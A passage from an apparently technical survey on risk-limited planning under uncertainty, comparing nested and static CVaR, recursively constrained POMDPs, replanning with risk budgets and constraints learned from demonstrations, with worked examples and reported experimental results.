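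Lin and colleagues credit this to time consistency. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time consistency, because the two rival methods never update their beliefs during the six rounds, while the nested gambler updates after every round, even one in which it stakes nothing. A planner with a static CVaR objective and the posterior in its state would also have learned to bet, but the experiment did not include one. The results are therefore good evidence for planning with a posterior but little evidence about nesting. The advantage vanished with 100 past bets instead of ten, when the single estimate won 9.45 on average and the nested method 9.26.

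The exact calculation took 66 seconds for betting and 49 minutes for inventory. An approximation took 5 seconds and just under 4 minutes, with slightly worse results. CVaR becomes an ordinary expectation once the threshold u is fixed, so the approximation searches over thresholds by gradient descent. It can only overstate the optimal cost, but Lin and colleagues have no bound on the error.

### A claimed inequality that fails

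Lin and colleagues also claim that the nested value is always at least as high as the static one. If so, keeping the nested value within a limit would keep the static value within it too.

They first replace the inner CVaR with an expectation, which can only lower the value, and then say that the result is the static objective. Only the first step is valid. After the first observation, the inner expectation averages over the updated posterior, so it mixes all the candidates that are still possible. The static objective follows one candidate θ from start to finish and only then compares candidates. Mixing averages extreme candidates with moderate ones, which can lower the risk.

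A coin example shows this. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4, with equal chance. The agent sees one toss and then pays 1 if the second toss is heads. With α = 0.5, the static value is 0.75, the expected cost in the worse case, where the probability of heads is 3/4.

For the nested value, suppose the first toss is heads. The worse coin then has probability 0.75 and fills the whole worst half, so the risk is 0.75. If the first toss is tails, the worse coin has probability 0.25. It fills only half of the tail and the better coin fills the rest, so the risk is 0.5. The nested value is the average of these two risks under the worse coin, which is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.6875. This is below 0.75, so the inequality fails.

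The inequality would hold if the coin were redrawn from the posterior before each toss. The nested equation in effect treats the parameter this way, because it evaluates the candidates again at every stage.

### Hidden costs and online data

The equation above assumes that the agent can see everything except θ. Fan and Ruszczyński (2018) extended risk-averse control to partially observed systems. *Risk Filtering and Risk-Averse Control of Markovian Systems Subject to Model Uncertainty* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Ruszczyński, 2022) studies systems whose model is uncertain.

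The basic recursion adds each cost when the agent learns it, but under partial observation the agent may never learn some costs. For example, an agent that enters the zone after a sign may never find out whether the zone was forbidden. The designer then has to decide how to turn a 0.2 belief that it was forbidden into a cost. The expected cost is 2, which favours entering over the detour, while CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10, which favours the detour. This choice is part of the risk measure, and time consistency doesn't determine it.

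In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025), the agent keeps acting and collecting data with no fixed end. Solving for every future posterior would be impractical, so the agent plans as if its current posterior will never change. It acts on that plan for a while, updates the posterior with the new data and plans again.

Wang and Zhou prove that for a fixed policy this method tends to underestimate the true value. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. For CVaR the gap is also proportional to the average of the worst α share of a standard normal distribution, which is about 0.8 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1. They also prove that the total reward the agent loses by not knowing the best policy grows more slowly than the time it spends learning, so the average loss tends to zero.

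The online version loses the consistency that motivated nesting. In the zone example, an agent that expects its belief to stay at 0.02 calculates a CVaR of 0.02 × 10/0.1 = 2 for entering, and plans to enter. The plan holds only if the agent learns nothing new. When the sign appears, it updates its belief to 0.2, calculates a CVaR of 10 and turns back.

### Conservatism compounds

At each stage, nested CVaR averages the worst α share of values that are already tail averages. After k stages, the result can be an average over only the worst α^k share of outcomes.

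Suppose a loss of 10 requires three unlucky events in a row, each with probability 0.1. The loss has probability 0.001, and its static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.001 × 10/0.1 = 0.1. If the agent observes the events one at a time, the nested CVaR is 10, so the agent treats the loss as if it were certain.

The nested risk therefore depends on how often the agent updates its posterior, even when the possible costs and their probabilities stay the same. In the zone example, with α = 0.5 and a plan that always enters, the risk is 0.02 × 10/0.5 = 0.4 if the agent never looks for a sign. If it looks, the risk is 0.2 × 10/0.5 = 4 after it sees a sign and 0.1 × 4/0.5 = 0.8 at the start.

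Now suppose the agent first sees a post in the distance, with probability 0.3, and a third of posts carry the sign. The risk on seeing the post is 4/(3 × 0.5), or 2.67, and the risk at the start is 0.3 × 2.67/0.5 = 1.6. Each extra observation has doubled it. If a different route had a certain cost of 1, an agent that noticed only the sign would reject that route, while an agent with better eyesight would take it. (This is one way in which a risk-averse planner can come to dislike information.)

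For a robot, the number of updates may depend on an incidental detail such as its camera's frame rate. Choosing α does not specify how cautious the robot will be unless the designer also fixes the update schedule.

### When the nested value is too low

Nested CVaR can be lower than static CVaR, even though conservatism compounds. Iancu and colleagues show this by example, and report that practitioners often believe nested CVaR is always at least as high.

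A smaller example has two equally likely branches with three equally likely costs in each. The costs are 40, 0 and 0 in branch A, and 20, 20 and 20 in branch B. Let α = 2/3. The worst two costs average 20 in each branch, so the nested value is 20. The static value is 25, the average of the worst four of the six costs (40, 20, 20 and 20).

The nested calculation had to take two costs from each branch, so it included a cost of 0 from branch A and left out a cost of 20 from branch B. The static calculation could take one cost from A and three from B. With a limit of 22 on the nested value, this plan would pass even though its average cost over the worst two thirds of runs exceeds 22.

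The extra caution has to come at the later stage, because making the measure stricter at the start doesn't help. Even if the agent took the maximum over the two branches, the value would still be 20, since both have already been scored at 20.

### Bounds on the gap

Iancu and colleagues worked out how far apart the two measures can be when costs are never negative. Let the static CVaR have level α, and let the nested measure use levels α₁, α₂, …, α_k at its k stages. Then

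nested value ≤ max{ 1, α/(α₁ · α₂ · … · α_k) } × static value

If every stage uses the original α, the nested value can be up to (1/α)^(k−1) times the static one. The loss that needed three pieces of bad luck reaches this limit, with a nested value 100 times its static value (10 versus 0.1). The nested value never exceeds the static one if the product of the stage levels is at least α, as with two stages at √α.

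A safety limit usually needs the opposite guarantee, a nested value that is never too low. The tightest coherent and time-consistent measure with this property comes from making the static measure's set of distributions rectangular. For CVaR, the result is again a nested CVaR, with a level that depends on the probability p of reaching the current situation:

- if p is at most 1 − α, the agent uses the maximum;
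- otherwise, it uses CVaR at level (p − 1 + α)/p.

In the example with two branches, p is 1/2 and α is 2/3, so the level within each branch is 1/3. At that level the branches score 40 and 20, and applying CVaR to these scores at the original level of 2/3 gives 35, which is above 25. In the zone example with α = 0.1, the rule requires the maximum whether or not the sign appears, because neither observation has a probability above 0.9. At the strict levels that safety limits normally use, guaranteeing an upper bound therefore means planning for the worst case almost as soon as the first evidence arrives.

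A designer can get a less conservative guarantee from a lower bound than from an upper bound. Take two stages with ten equally likely branches at each, and a static CVaR at α = 0.04. The best nested upper bound uses the maximum at both stages and can be four times the static value. A nested CVaR with a level of 0.2 at both stages can be lower than the static value, but the formulas of Iancu and colleagues imply that it is never less than half of it. The designer can therefore guarantee the static limit by applying half of that limit to the nested CVaR. Iancu and colleagues found that in two-stage problems the best lower bound is always closer to the static measure than the best upper bound is. With more stages, the best lower bound is much harder to compute.

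### Replies from the defenders

Defenders can answer the objection that nested risk measures are too cautious by choosing a looser level for each stage. With 252 daily stages and an overall α of 0.05, a daily level of about 0.988 keeps the product at 0.05, and each step averages over nearly all outcomes. This prevents the measure from overstating risk, but the designer has to know the number of updates in advance and must change the level whenever the schedule changes.

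They can also point out that the worst-case growth need not occur. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* tests two agents that trade shares over 252 daily stages to offset the risk of an option they have sold. One minimises nested CVaR and the other minimises static CVaR. The estimated nested risk was between about 5 and 19 times the static risk, depending on α and the training method. That is far below what 252 rounds of compounding could produce, but it is still a large difference. The estimates were also unreliable. At α = 0.05, one version of the method gave a nested risk of 108 dollars, while a slower calculation for the same policy gave 154.

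The same test also shows that the better policy depends on when one starts counting. The table compares the static agent with one of the nested agents, both trained at α = 0.05.

| Time to expiry at the start of the test | Static agent, CVaR of loss | Nested agent, CVaR of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| 10 months | 4.16 | 4.34 |
| 8 months | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| 6 months | 4.35 | 3.64 |
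| 2 months | 4.63 | 3.58 |

The static agent has the lower tail risk over the full year, as expected, because that is what it optimizes. It also made an average profit of 0.22 dollars, while the nested agent lost an average of 1.11 dollars. Over the last eight months or less, the nested agent has the lower tail risk. Someone who takes over the position halfway through the year would therefore prefer the nested policy.

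However, the test put the static agent at a disadvantage. Bäuerle and Ott showed that an agent committed to a static CVaR needs its running total of costs as an input, but the state in this test leaves out the cash account. A static agent with access to its past losses might have done better over either period.

Another reply is that both earlier approaches let an agent standing at the sign enter partly because of runs in which no sign appears. An agent using a nested risk measure considers only what can still happen, as Shapiro requires. At α = 0.1 it takes the detour, however rare the sign is.

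A drawback of nested risk measures is that their values do not correspond to anything a designer can count. A static CVaR of 2 is an average over the worst tenth of runs, but a nested CVaR of 10 for the same plan cannot be interpreted this way. Iancu and colleagues make this point about nested measures generally, and managers they spoke to suspected that the results would be too conservative. A regulator could check the static figure against accident records, but checking the nested one would require trusting the model for every intermediate belief.

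Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on whether one should always prefer a plan that is safer in every later situation, the principle from which the argument began. In the zone example, this principle selects the plan whose worst tenth of runs have the higher average cost. A designer who cares about results over many runs therefore has a good reason to reject it, despite its intuitive appeal. The principle is more persuasive when each later situation involves different people, because they gain nothing from safe runs elsewhere.

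## The case for reapplying the limit at every new belief

An agent that uses a nested risk measure takes the detour when it sees the sign, but the measure's values are hard to interpret. An agent can be just as careful using an ordinary probability or expected cost if it must meet the limit again at every belief it reaches. Under this principle, an agent should never knowingly exceed the limit given its current evidence, even if its first plan allowed it.

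### The rover in the cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that has to choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but contains rocks with probability 0.5, and driving over them causes wheel damage with a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover must keep its expected cost at or below 5. Before choosing, it gets a reading of tunnel A's terrain that is correct 80% of the time.

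A bad reading raises the probability of rocks to 0.8, so entering tunnel A then has an expected cost of 8. The optimal constrained plan enters anyway. After a good reading the expected cost is only 2, and the two readings are equally likely, so the average over both is 5, exactly the limit. (Ho and colleagues attribute the result to a low probability of getting the bad reading, but on their own figures it comes up half the time.)

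They call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In some runs, determined by chance, the agent takes an action that is expected to exceed the limit, even though it has an alternative that is not. They attribute the behaviour to how the problem is posed rather than to any particular algorithm, and their example shows that it can occur even when the plan is deterministic.

The name is somewhat loaded, because the planner has done what its designer asked. Ho and colleagues accept that the behaviour is mathematically correct, but they object that a limit set only at the start does not distinguish bad luck from harm the agent had good reason to expect. If the rover enters tunnel A after a good reading and hits rocks, its operator can defend the decision by citing the information the rover had, but if it enters after a bad reading, the operator can argue only that the reading might have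 been different.

A practical argument also applies to any agent that replans. In a simplified version of the cave, the rover can take a bypass at the start that is worth 10 and has an expected cost of 5. It can also drive up to the tunnels and plan to enter A whatever the reading, which is worth 12 and has the same expected cost. But a rover that solves the problem again after a bad reading will not enter A, and in simulation it earned 6.12 on average. If it had planned for this at the start, it would have taken the bypass and earned 10. Philosophers call this sophisticated choice, in contrast to the resolute choice of an agent that sticks to its first plan.

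### A limit at every reachable belief

Ho and colleagues build that foresight into the problem. Their starting point is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the agent cannot see the full state and acts on a belief about it. A constrained POMDP limits the expected total cost from the start. Their recursively constrained version requires, at every belief b that the plan may reach,

W + γᵗ · V_C(b) ≤ L

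Here W is the agent's expected cost over the first t steps, V_C(b) is the expected cost of the rest of the plan, γ is the discount factor and L is the original limit. At t = 0 the new requirement is the same as the ordinary constraint, so any plan that meets the new requirement also meets the old one.

The agent can keep track of the requirement with a single number, the remaining bound d. It starts at L, and after action a it becomes

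d′ = (d − C(b, a)) / γ

where C(b, a) is the expected immediate cost. The rest of the plan must always have an expected cost of at most d. Past risk therefore counts against the agent, unlike under resetting. And because d′ does not depend on what the agent observes next, a dangerous branch cannot borrow unused allowance from a safe one, as it can with the risk-to-go.

The agent records the cost it expected when it acted and never revises that figure. Ignoring discounting, a rover that enters tunnel A after a good reading records a cost of 2 and has a bound of 3 left, even if it then detects wheel damage with a cost of 10. This fits the principle of judging each action on the evidence available at the time. If the rover revised the recorded cost to 10, it would be over the limit through bad luck alone, and no later action could bring it back under.

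The recursive limit is also looser than a worst-case limit, which would keep the rover out of tunnel A even after a good reading because the damage could still be 10.

Ho and colleagues prove that if any plan meets all these limits, some optimal plan involves no randomization. In an ordinary constrained POMDP, the best plan may be a random mixture of a rewarding action that exceeds the limit and a safer one that does not. Under the recursive limit, each action in a mixture has to be permissible by itself, because the bound falls by the full expected cost of whichever action the agent picks. The agent therefore loses nothing by always taking the best one.

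They also prove that Bellman's principle holds if the state is the pair (b, d). If an agent solves the problem again from any later pair, the rest of its plan is still optimal, so the reversal no longer occurs.

### Searching for a permitted plan

The ARCS algorithm builds a tree of possible futures in which each node is a belief together with its remaining bound. It first computes a fallback policy with roughly the lowest possible expected cost. It then extends the tree, half the time by following the most promising actions and half the time at random. Working back towards the root, it considers only the actions at each node whose expected cost fits within the bound, and selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It discards any node from which even the lowest-cost policy would exceed the bound, along with every action that might lead there.

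The tree must be finite, so the agent switches to the fallback policy when it reaches a leaf. If that policy never has an expected cost above m in a single step, its discounted future cost is at most m/(1 − γ). When this is no more than d, the agent is guaranteed to stay within its bound from then on. ARCS stops when it has this guarantee at every leaf the plan can reach and the plan's reward is close enough to the best possible. Any plan it returns is permitted and nearly optimal, but on some problems the search may never stop.

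### Committed, re-solved and recursive planners

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with a committed planner, an existing algorithm called CGCP that meets the limit only from the start. They also tested a version of CGCP that solves the problem again at every step, using its updated belief and remaining bound. The test problems were:

- the simplified cave;
- a game in which the agent pays to listen before opening one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger;
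- RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks on a grid to collect;
- a larger cave with three tunnels.

| Problem (limit) | Committed, violation rate | Committed, reward | Re-solved, violation rate | Re-solved, reward | ARCS, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave (5) | 0.51 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger (3) | 0.75 | −1.69 | 0.14 | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks (1) | 0.51 | 10.43 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 6.52 |
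| RockSample, 7 rocks (1) | 0.41 | 11.98 | 0.18 | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks (1) | 0.36 | 10.78 | 0.20 | 11.17 | 6.61 |
| Three tunnels (1) | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 1.03 |

ARCS had no violations on any of these problems. A violation here is a run in which the remaining bound falls below zero, which the committed planner was not designed to prevent. It was designed to limit average cost, and it did that well, with an average at or below the limit on four problems and less than 4% above it on the other two. The violation rates therefore measure how often the two kinds of limit conflict, and they conflict often enough that the cave example is not unusual.

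The results for the re-solved planner are more damaging, because many real systems work this way. Re-solving lowered the reward on five of the six problems and still left violations on five. With four rocks it did worse on both counts, as violations rose from 0.51 to 0.78 and the reward fell from 10.43 to 1.68. (Ho and colleagues write that re-solving reduces violations but not to zero. Their table has an exception to each half of that statement, since the rate rises with four rocks and reaches zero in the simplified cave.)

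The re-solved planner can exceed the limit even though it subtracts its past expected cost, because each new plan has to meet the remaining bound only on average over its future observations and its own random choices. With a bound of 1 left, for example, it may choose with equal probability between an action with an expected cost of 2 and one with no cost. If it selects the first, its expected cost is already over the bound.

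Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, find a related weakness in online planners, which can choose actions short-sightedly when they apply a single penalty weight to constraint cost throughout the search. Their method learns a separate weight for each history, and they report safer outcomes on a toy example and two large problems.

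*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) still sets its limit only at the start, on the expected total cost of an episode. In one of its tests, a near-optimal constrained policy has an expected cost of 0.684, under the limit of about 0.692, while an unconstrained policy has an expected cost of 1.302. The constraint works as written in this test, but these averages don't show whether the agent takes large risks after particular observations.

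### The unused allowance

The recursive limit can leave much of the risk the designer allowed unused. Suppose the limit in the zone example is a violation probability of 0.05, and the agent has to meet it again after seeing the sign. Entering at that point has a violation probability of 0.2. If the agent may randomize, it can enter with probability 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Only a tenth of runs have a sign, so the total violation probability is 0.005, a tenth of the limit.

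The formulation of Ho and colleagues is stricter still. It assumes the agent knows the outcome of the coin toss when it acts. An agent that has drawn "enter" would then knowingly take a risk of 0.2, so the agent must always take the detour. Over 1,000 runs, the three agents compare as follows.

| Agent | Entries after a sign | Expected violations | Detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original plan | 100 | 20 | 0 |
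| Reapplies the limit, may toss a coin | 25 | 5 | 75 |
| Meets the recursive limit | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The waste grows as the warning gets rarer. If the warning appears with probability p and the other branches are safe, an agent that reapplies the limit can use at most a fraction p of the original allowance. The caution also loses more than it saves on the example's own scale. The last agent's 100 detours add up to a loss of 400, while the 20 violations it avoids would have added up to a loss of 200.

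A limit is a ceiling, so nobody is wronged if part of the allowance goes unused. But the agent gives up reward, and how much depends heavily on the problem. With seven rocks, ARCS earned only 2% less than the committed planner. In the three tunnels it earned 36% less, and its average cost was 0.44 against a limit of 1. The committed planner entered the most rewarding tunnel about half the time even after observing rocks there, whereas ARCS never entered it.

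Some of the shortfall comes from the algorithm rather than the limit. Ho and colleagues also ran the problem with seven rocks under a limit of 1,000, which was too high to rule out any plan. After 1,000 seconds, ARCS had found a plan worth 15.3, while CGCP and a standard planner with no constraints had each found one worth 24.0. On larger problems, the rewards in the table therefore probably overstate how much reward is lost to the recursive limit.

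A better reply is that a designer who thinks a one-in-five risk is tolerable after a rare warning can set the limit at each belief to 0.2 and keep a separate limit of 0.05 on the whole episode. The agent will then enter after the sign, but it would refuse if the sign raised the probability of a forbidden zone to 0.3. This forces the designer to state how much risk is acceptable on a single occasion, which a limit on the average does not specify. The limit on the whole episode would still need one of the earlier methods to keep it consistent.

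Limits applied at each belief also have a practical advantage over nested risk measures, because people can check them against records. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, no more than the permitted share of the runs in which it acted on the same evidence should end in a violation.

Meeting the limit at every later belief guarantees that a plan meets the original limit only for quantities that average across branches, such as expected costs and violation probabilities. The guarantee does not hold for CVaR. In Chow and Pavone's example, a plan met the CVaR limit in both later states but exceeded it at the start, so a designer who reapplies a CVaR limit also has to check it at the start.

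### When nothing is permitted

A more serious difficulty is that the agent may reach a belief from which every available action exceeds the limit. In Haviv's example this happens in half of all runs, so no plan can meet the limit at every belief. The results of Ho and colleagues apply only when such a plan exists.

Their equation gives an infinite cost to any belief with no permitted plan. Multiplying that cost by any nonzero probability leaves it infinite, so the agent must avoid every action that could lead to such a belief. Suppose a robot can save an hour by using a corridor. With probability 0.001 it will find a sign inside, after which going on and turning back each have a violation probability of 0.06. The corridor adds only 0.00006 to the total risk, but a limit of 0.05 at every belief rules it out.

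Ho and colleagues present their formulation as a compromise between limits on the average and limits on the worst case. It is a compromise for the hidden state, where the agent may take some risk, but a worst-case rule for future evidence, because a single unlucky observation can rule out a plan. The rule is therefore much more practical if the agent always has a safe way out, such as the detour in the zone example.

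### Replanning with constraints learned from demonstrations

A robot that has learned its constraints from a few demonstrations often has no such guarantee. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) study such robots in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. Their method finds all the constraints, within a chosen family of shapes, under which the demonstrations would be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve them. In the main experiments, it treats these constraints as equally probable. When the robot senses something during execution, the method rules out the constraints that the new evidence contradicts and plans again.

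Their planner can accept a fixed limit on the probability of a violation, but the versions that replan during execution do not use one. One version picks the plan with the lowest violation probability under the current belief. The other minimises the plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe. Neither accounts for risks the robot has already taken. The second version also has no ceiling on risk, so it would choose a path that costs 1 and has a 30% chance of being safe (a score of 3.33) over a perfectly safe path that costs 4.

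The first version was tested on a simulated quadrotor that carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. The quadrotor had been given one demonstration and could detect a violation only after committing it. Over many possible true constraints, the first version averaged 0.54 violations per task, compared with 1.30 for a planner that sampled possible constraints and satisfied as many as it could, and 9.10 for an optimistic planner that avoided only places known to be unsafe.

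These results are good compared with the alternatives, but no ordinary risk limit would have allowed the plans that produced them. The first plan satisfied 69.1% of the possible constraints, which left a 31% chance of a violation. If it failed, the next plan satisfied only 54.9% of the constraints that were still possible, and the three after that satisfied 56.3%, 73.9% and 98.0%. Even a limit of 25% would have ruled out the first four plans. A quadrotor under that limit would have had to stay in place or wait for more demonstrations.

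Chou and colleagues avoid this deadlock by having the robot choose the safest available plan instead of requiring one that is safe enough. The robot always has a plan to follow, but nobody can tell in advance how much risk it will accept. The percentages also show that more evidence does not always give the robot a safer option, since the safest plan after the first violation was more dangerous than the original one.

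Another of their experiments shows the effect of having a safe way out. A simulated quadrotor flew through a maze, using a laser sensor with a range of two metres. It minimised cost divided by the probability of safety, but it also had to be able to see any possibly blocked spot in time to brake before reaching it. It could therefore try a promising gap without risking a collision, and switch to a prepared alternative if the gap was closed. Its average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that entered only places known to be safe and 5.51 for an optimistic one. The robot kept to a very strict rule at every belief and still had a low average cost, because it could look before committing itself.

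Updating the belief can be slow. A laser scan with 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds to process, but when a robot arm bumped into something and its sensors could not detect which part of the arm had made contact, the update took 30 minutes. The method can prepare alternative plans beforehand, but only for surprises that its model includes.

Later work from Glen Chou's group has tried to reduce the need for replanning. The active learning method of Qiu and colleagues, described earlier, reduces uncertainty before deployment by choosing the start and goal of each new demonstration so that the expert's shortest path would touch an uncertain part of the boundary.

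Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, learn constraints from video by tracking a few points on each object. They plan with a single estimate of each constraint and add safety margins for errors in perception and in the learned model of motion. In one rope-handling task, the margin for errors in the learned constraint increased the required clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 centimetres, and a further margin covered errors that build up during execution. All 1,000 simulated plans for a small car and all 1,000 for a robot arm satisfied the learned constraints. With the rope, which is harder to predict, 95% of plans satisfied them and 92% avoided the real obstacle. Such margins protect against errors whose size the designer has estimated beforehand, but they do not determine how much risk the robot may take if it discovers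 a new constraint during execution.

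## Whether replanning uses up the original safety margin

Some of the replanning agents described so far subtract the risk they have already taken from the limit, and others don't. The simplest rule, resetting, gives every new plan the full original limit, regardless of past risk. Each plan is within the limit when the agent adopts it, but the whole episode may not be. That depends on how much risk the agent took before it replanned and on what it can still do in the bad branches.

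### One replan before any risk

Suppose the agent takes no risk until a piece of evidence arrives, and then replans once. Let pᵢ be the probability of evidence i, and rᵢ the violation probability of the plan the agent adopts after seeing it. Then

P(violation) = Σ pᵢ · rᵢ

If every rᵢ is at most δ, their average is also at most δ, so the episode stays within the original limit. In the zone example, resetting lowers the total violation probability from 0.02 to zero because the agent switches to the detour after a sign.

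Replanning can still use up the original safety margin. If the first plan had a violation probability of 0.02 and the agent then switches to faster plans with a risk of 0.05 in both branches, the total risk rises to 0.05. That is within the designer's limit, but the original 0.02 was not a guarantee.

The argument fails if some branch has no plan within the limit. Suppose the safest plan after a sign had a violation probability of 0.3, and the agent used its full 0.05 whenever there was no sign. The total probability would be 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075. A planner that carried its allowance forward would have kept the total at 0.05 by limiting the risk in the branch without a sign to about 0.022.

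### The racetrack

More often, the margin disappears because the agent has already used it. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who wants to go as fast as possible through two sharp curves, with a total crash probability of at most 0.1. The driver can take the first curve at 100 or 70 mph and the second at 90 or 70 mph. On each curve, the faster speed has a crash probability of 0.1 and the slower speed is perfectly safe.

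The best plan is to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70. The driver gets through the first curve with probability 0.9. If the driver then solves the problem again with a fresh crash probability limit of 0.1, the best speed for the second curve is now 90. The total crash probability is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Both plans met the limit when the driver made them, but the first met it only because it included slowing down for the second curve, which the driver then didn't do. The limit applied to both curves together, so the driver couldn't disregard the risk of the first curve once it was over, as would be reasonable if each curve had its own limit. In 1,000 races this driver crashes about 190 times, while the limit permits 100.

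If an agent goes through k risky stretches, takes the full δ on each and resets after surviving it, its total violation probability is

1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ

With δ = 0.05, this is 0.10 after two stretches, 0.23 after five and 0.40 after ten.

A designer could solve the formula for the limit on each plan and apply that smaller limit from the start. *DiffCVaR* (2026), which describes a safety filter for robots, does this by limiting the risk in each of K intervals to at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K), which keeps the total risk at ε. For a total of 0.05 over ten intervals, the limit is about 0.0051 each. This protects the margin without tracking how much risk has already been used, but the designer has to know K in advance, and if the agent takes no risk in an interval, that interval's share is lost.

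Huang and colleagues show that a more natural way of dividing the limit, in proportion to the length of each plan, doesn't work. Suppose a mission lasts T steps, the planner looks only N steps ahead, and the total limit is δ. Each plan is then allowed a risk of δN/T. The planner may assign all of that risk to the first step and none to the later ones. Because it carries out only the first step before replanning, it can take the full δN/T at every step. Over T steps the risks can add up to δN, which is N times the limit.

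Suppose a mission has 100 steps, a limit of 0.01 on the probability of a violation, and a planner that looks ten steps ahead. Each plan may take a risk of 0.001. If the planner takes all of that risk at every step, the violation probability for the mission is about 0.095, nearly ten times the limit. This is a worst case because the planner must benefit from taking the risk at every step. A longer planning horizon increases this worst-case probability, although engineers normally expect looking further ahead to improve safety.

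### Why the error goes one way

Under a fixed plan, the violation probability changes with the evidence but keeps the same average, as the martingale formulation requires. For the driver, it starts at 0.1, then rises to 1 after a crash or falls to 0 after a safe first curve. Resetting raises the 0 back to 0.1, but nothing can lower the 1. In general, the planner takes more risk after good news. After bad news, either the harm has already happened or there may be no plan that meets the limit.

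Predictive controllers run into the second problem when disturbances have no upper bound. In *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) enlarge the permitted region just enough to make the control problem solvable again. They prove that the controller satisfies the enlarged constraints and that, on average, the need to enlarge them fades over time. This is sensible for a controller that has to act at every step. But if a limit applies in full in good states and is loosened in bad ones, the average can exceed the original limit.

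Resetting is also common in work on unknown constraints. Enwerem and colleagues use a robot hand to push an object into a slot it can't locate precisely, and the hand reapplies its full CVaR limit at every step under its latest posterior. They account for the repetition by adding up the risks, so if each of T plans has a violation probability of at most α, the probability that any of them fails is at most Tα.

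At α = 0.1 this bound is informative only for the first nine plans. The controller replans every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, so the guarantee lasts 0.45 seconds, less than the 0.6 seconds that a single plan covers. The true risk is probably much lower, because successive plans overlap and all depend on the same slot. The hand made no harmful contact in 11 trials at this setting, though a true contact rate as high as 24% could plausibly produce that result.

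### Charging for risk when the rule is unknown

On the racetrack, an agent knows whether it has crashed, but an agent with a posterior over constraints may enter a zone and learn only later, or never, whether the zone was forbidden. Later evidence therefore changes the probability that an earlier action was a violation, and the planner needs a rule for which probability to count against the risk limit.

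One rule charges each action at the belief the agent held when it acted, and never changes the entry. Let cₖ be the probability that the action at step k is a violation, given everything the agent knew just before taking it. Suppose the agent refuses any action that would bring the sum of its charges above δ. Then

P(any violation) ≤ E[number of violations] = E[Σ cₖ] ≤ δ

The first step holds because any run with a violation adds at least 1 to the violation count. The equality holds because cₖ is the probability of a violation at step k given what the agent knew, so the total charge and the number of violations have the same average over all runs. The last step holds because the charges never add up to more than δ on any run. The proof works however often the agent replans, and for whatever reason, as long as the agent's probabilities are right.

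The alternative is to recalculate the risk of past actions whenever evidence arrives and compare the updated figure with δ. This has some intuitive appeal, because if the agent learns that the zone it entered was allowed, it seems odd to keep counting that entry against the limit.

However, such refunds bring back the racetrack problem. For example, an agent with a risk limit of 0.05 might face ten zones, each independently forbidden with probability 0.05 and each containing a notice that reveals its status. Without refunds, the agent enters one zone and stops. With refunds, it enters the first zone, reads that it was allowed, resets its past risk to zero and enters the next. It continues until it enters a forbidden zone or has entered all ten, so its total violation probability is 0.40.

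The recalculated figures are correct on average. After the first entry, the recalculated risk falls by 0.05 with probability 0.95 and rises by 0.95 with probability 0.05, so the expected change is zero. The agent can use the decrease to take more risk later, but it can't offset the increase, because no later action has negative risk. The risk-to-go recursion avoids this by setting the allowances beforehand, so an agent can have a larger allowance after good news only if the planner left it a smaller one after some other observation.

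Never returning used risk to the budget has a drawback, because adding up the risk assigned to each possible violation can overstate the total. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) examines the size of this overstatement. The sum is exact if no two violations can happen in the same run. In a more typical case the overstatement is tiny, with assigned risks totaling 1% corresponding to a true failure probability of about 0.99%. The overstatement is largest when one violation implies all the others, as when an agent keeps entering the same zone.

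A planner that keeps a joint belief about the constraint and past violations can avoid this double counting by charging only for the probability that an action is the *first* violation. But suppose the agent enters the zone at a charge of 0.02 and then finds a sign that raises the probability that the zone is forbidden to 0.2. Entering again would add no charge, because if the zone is forbidden, the agent has already broken the rule. Under the ordinary charges, a second entry would be charged 0.2, which exceeds the remaining 0.03, so the agent would have to stay out. If a second violation does as much harm as the first, the ordinary charges are better, because they limit the expected number of violations and not just the probability of at least one.

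### A planner with a risk budget

Huang and colleagues build the first charging rule into an algorithm for driving among other vehicles, which they call risk-budget receding-horizon control. The vehicle starts with a budget ρ and repeats four steps:

1. It looks for the cheapest plan over the next N steps whose collision risks add up to no more than ρ.
2. If it finds one, it carries out the first action and subtracts that action's risk from ρ.
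3. If it doesn't, it brakes as hard as it can, then stays put until some plan fits the budget.
4. It adds a fixed amount r to the budget, which is zero if the designer wants a single limit for the whole task.

For each action, the algorithm deducts from the allowed risk both the risk of a collision at the next step and the risk of a collision during an emergency stop from there. It deducts the emergency-stop risk in advance and does not restore it if the vehicle never brakes. It counts a stationary vehicle as safe, even if another vehicle drives into it.

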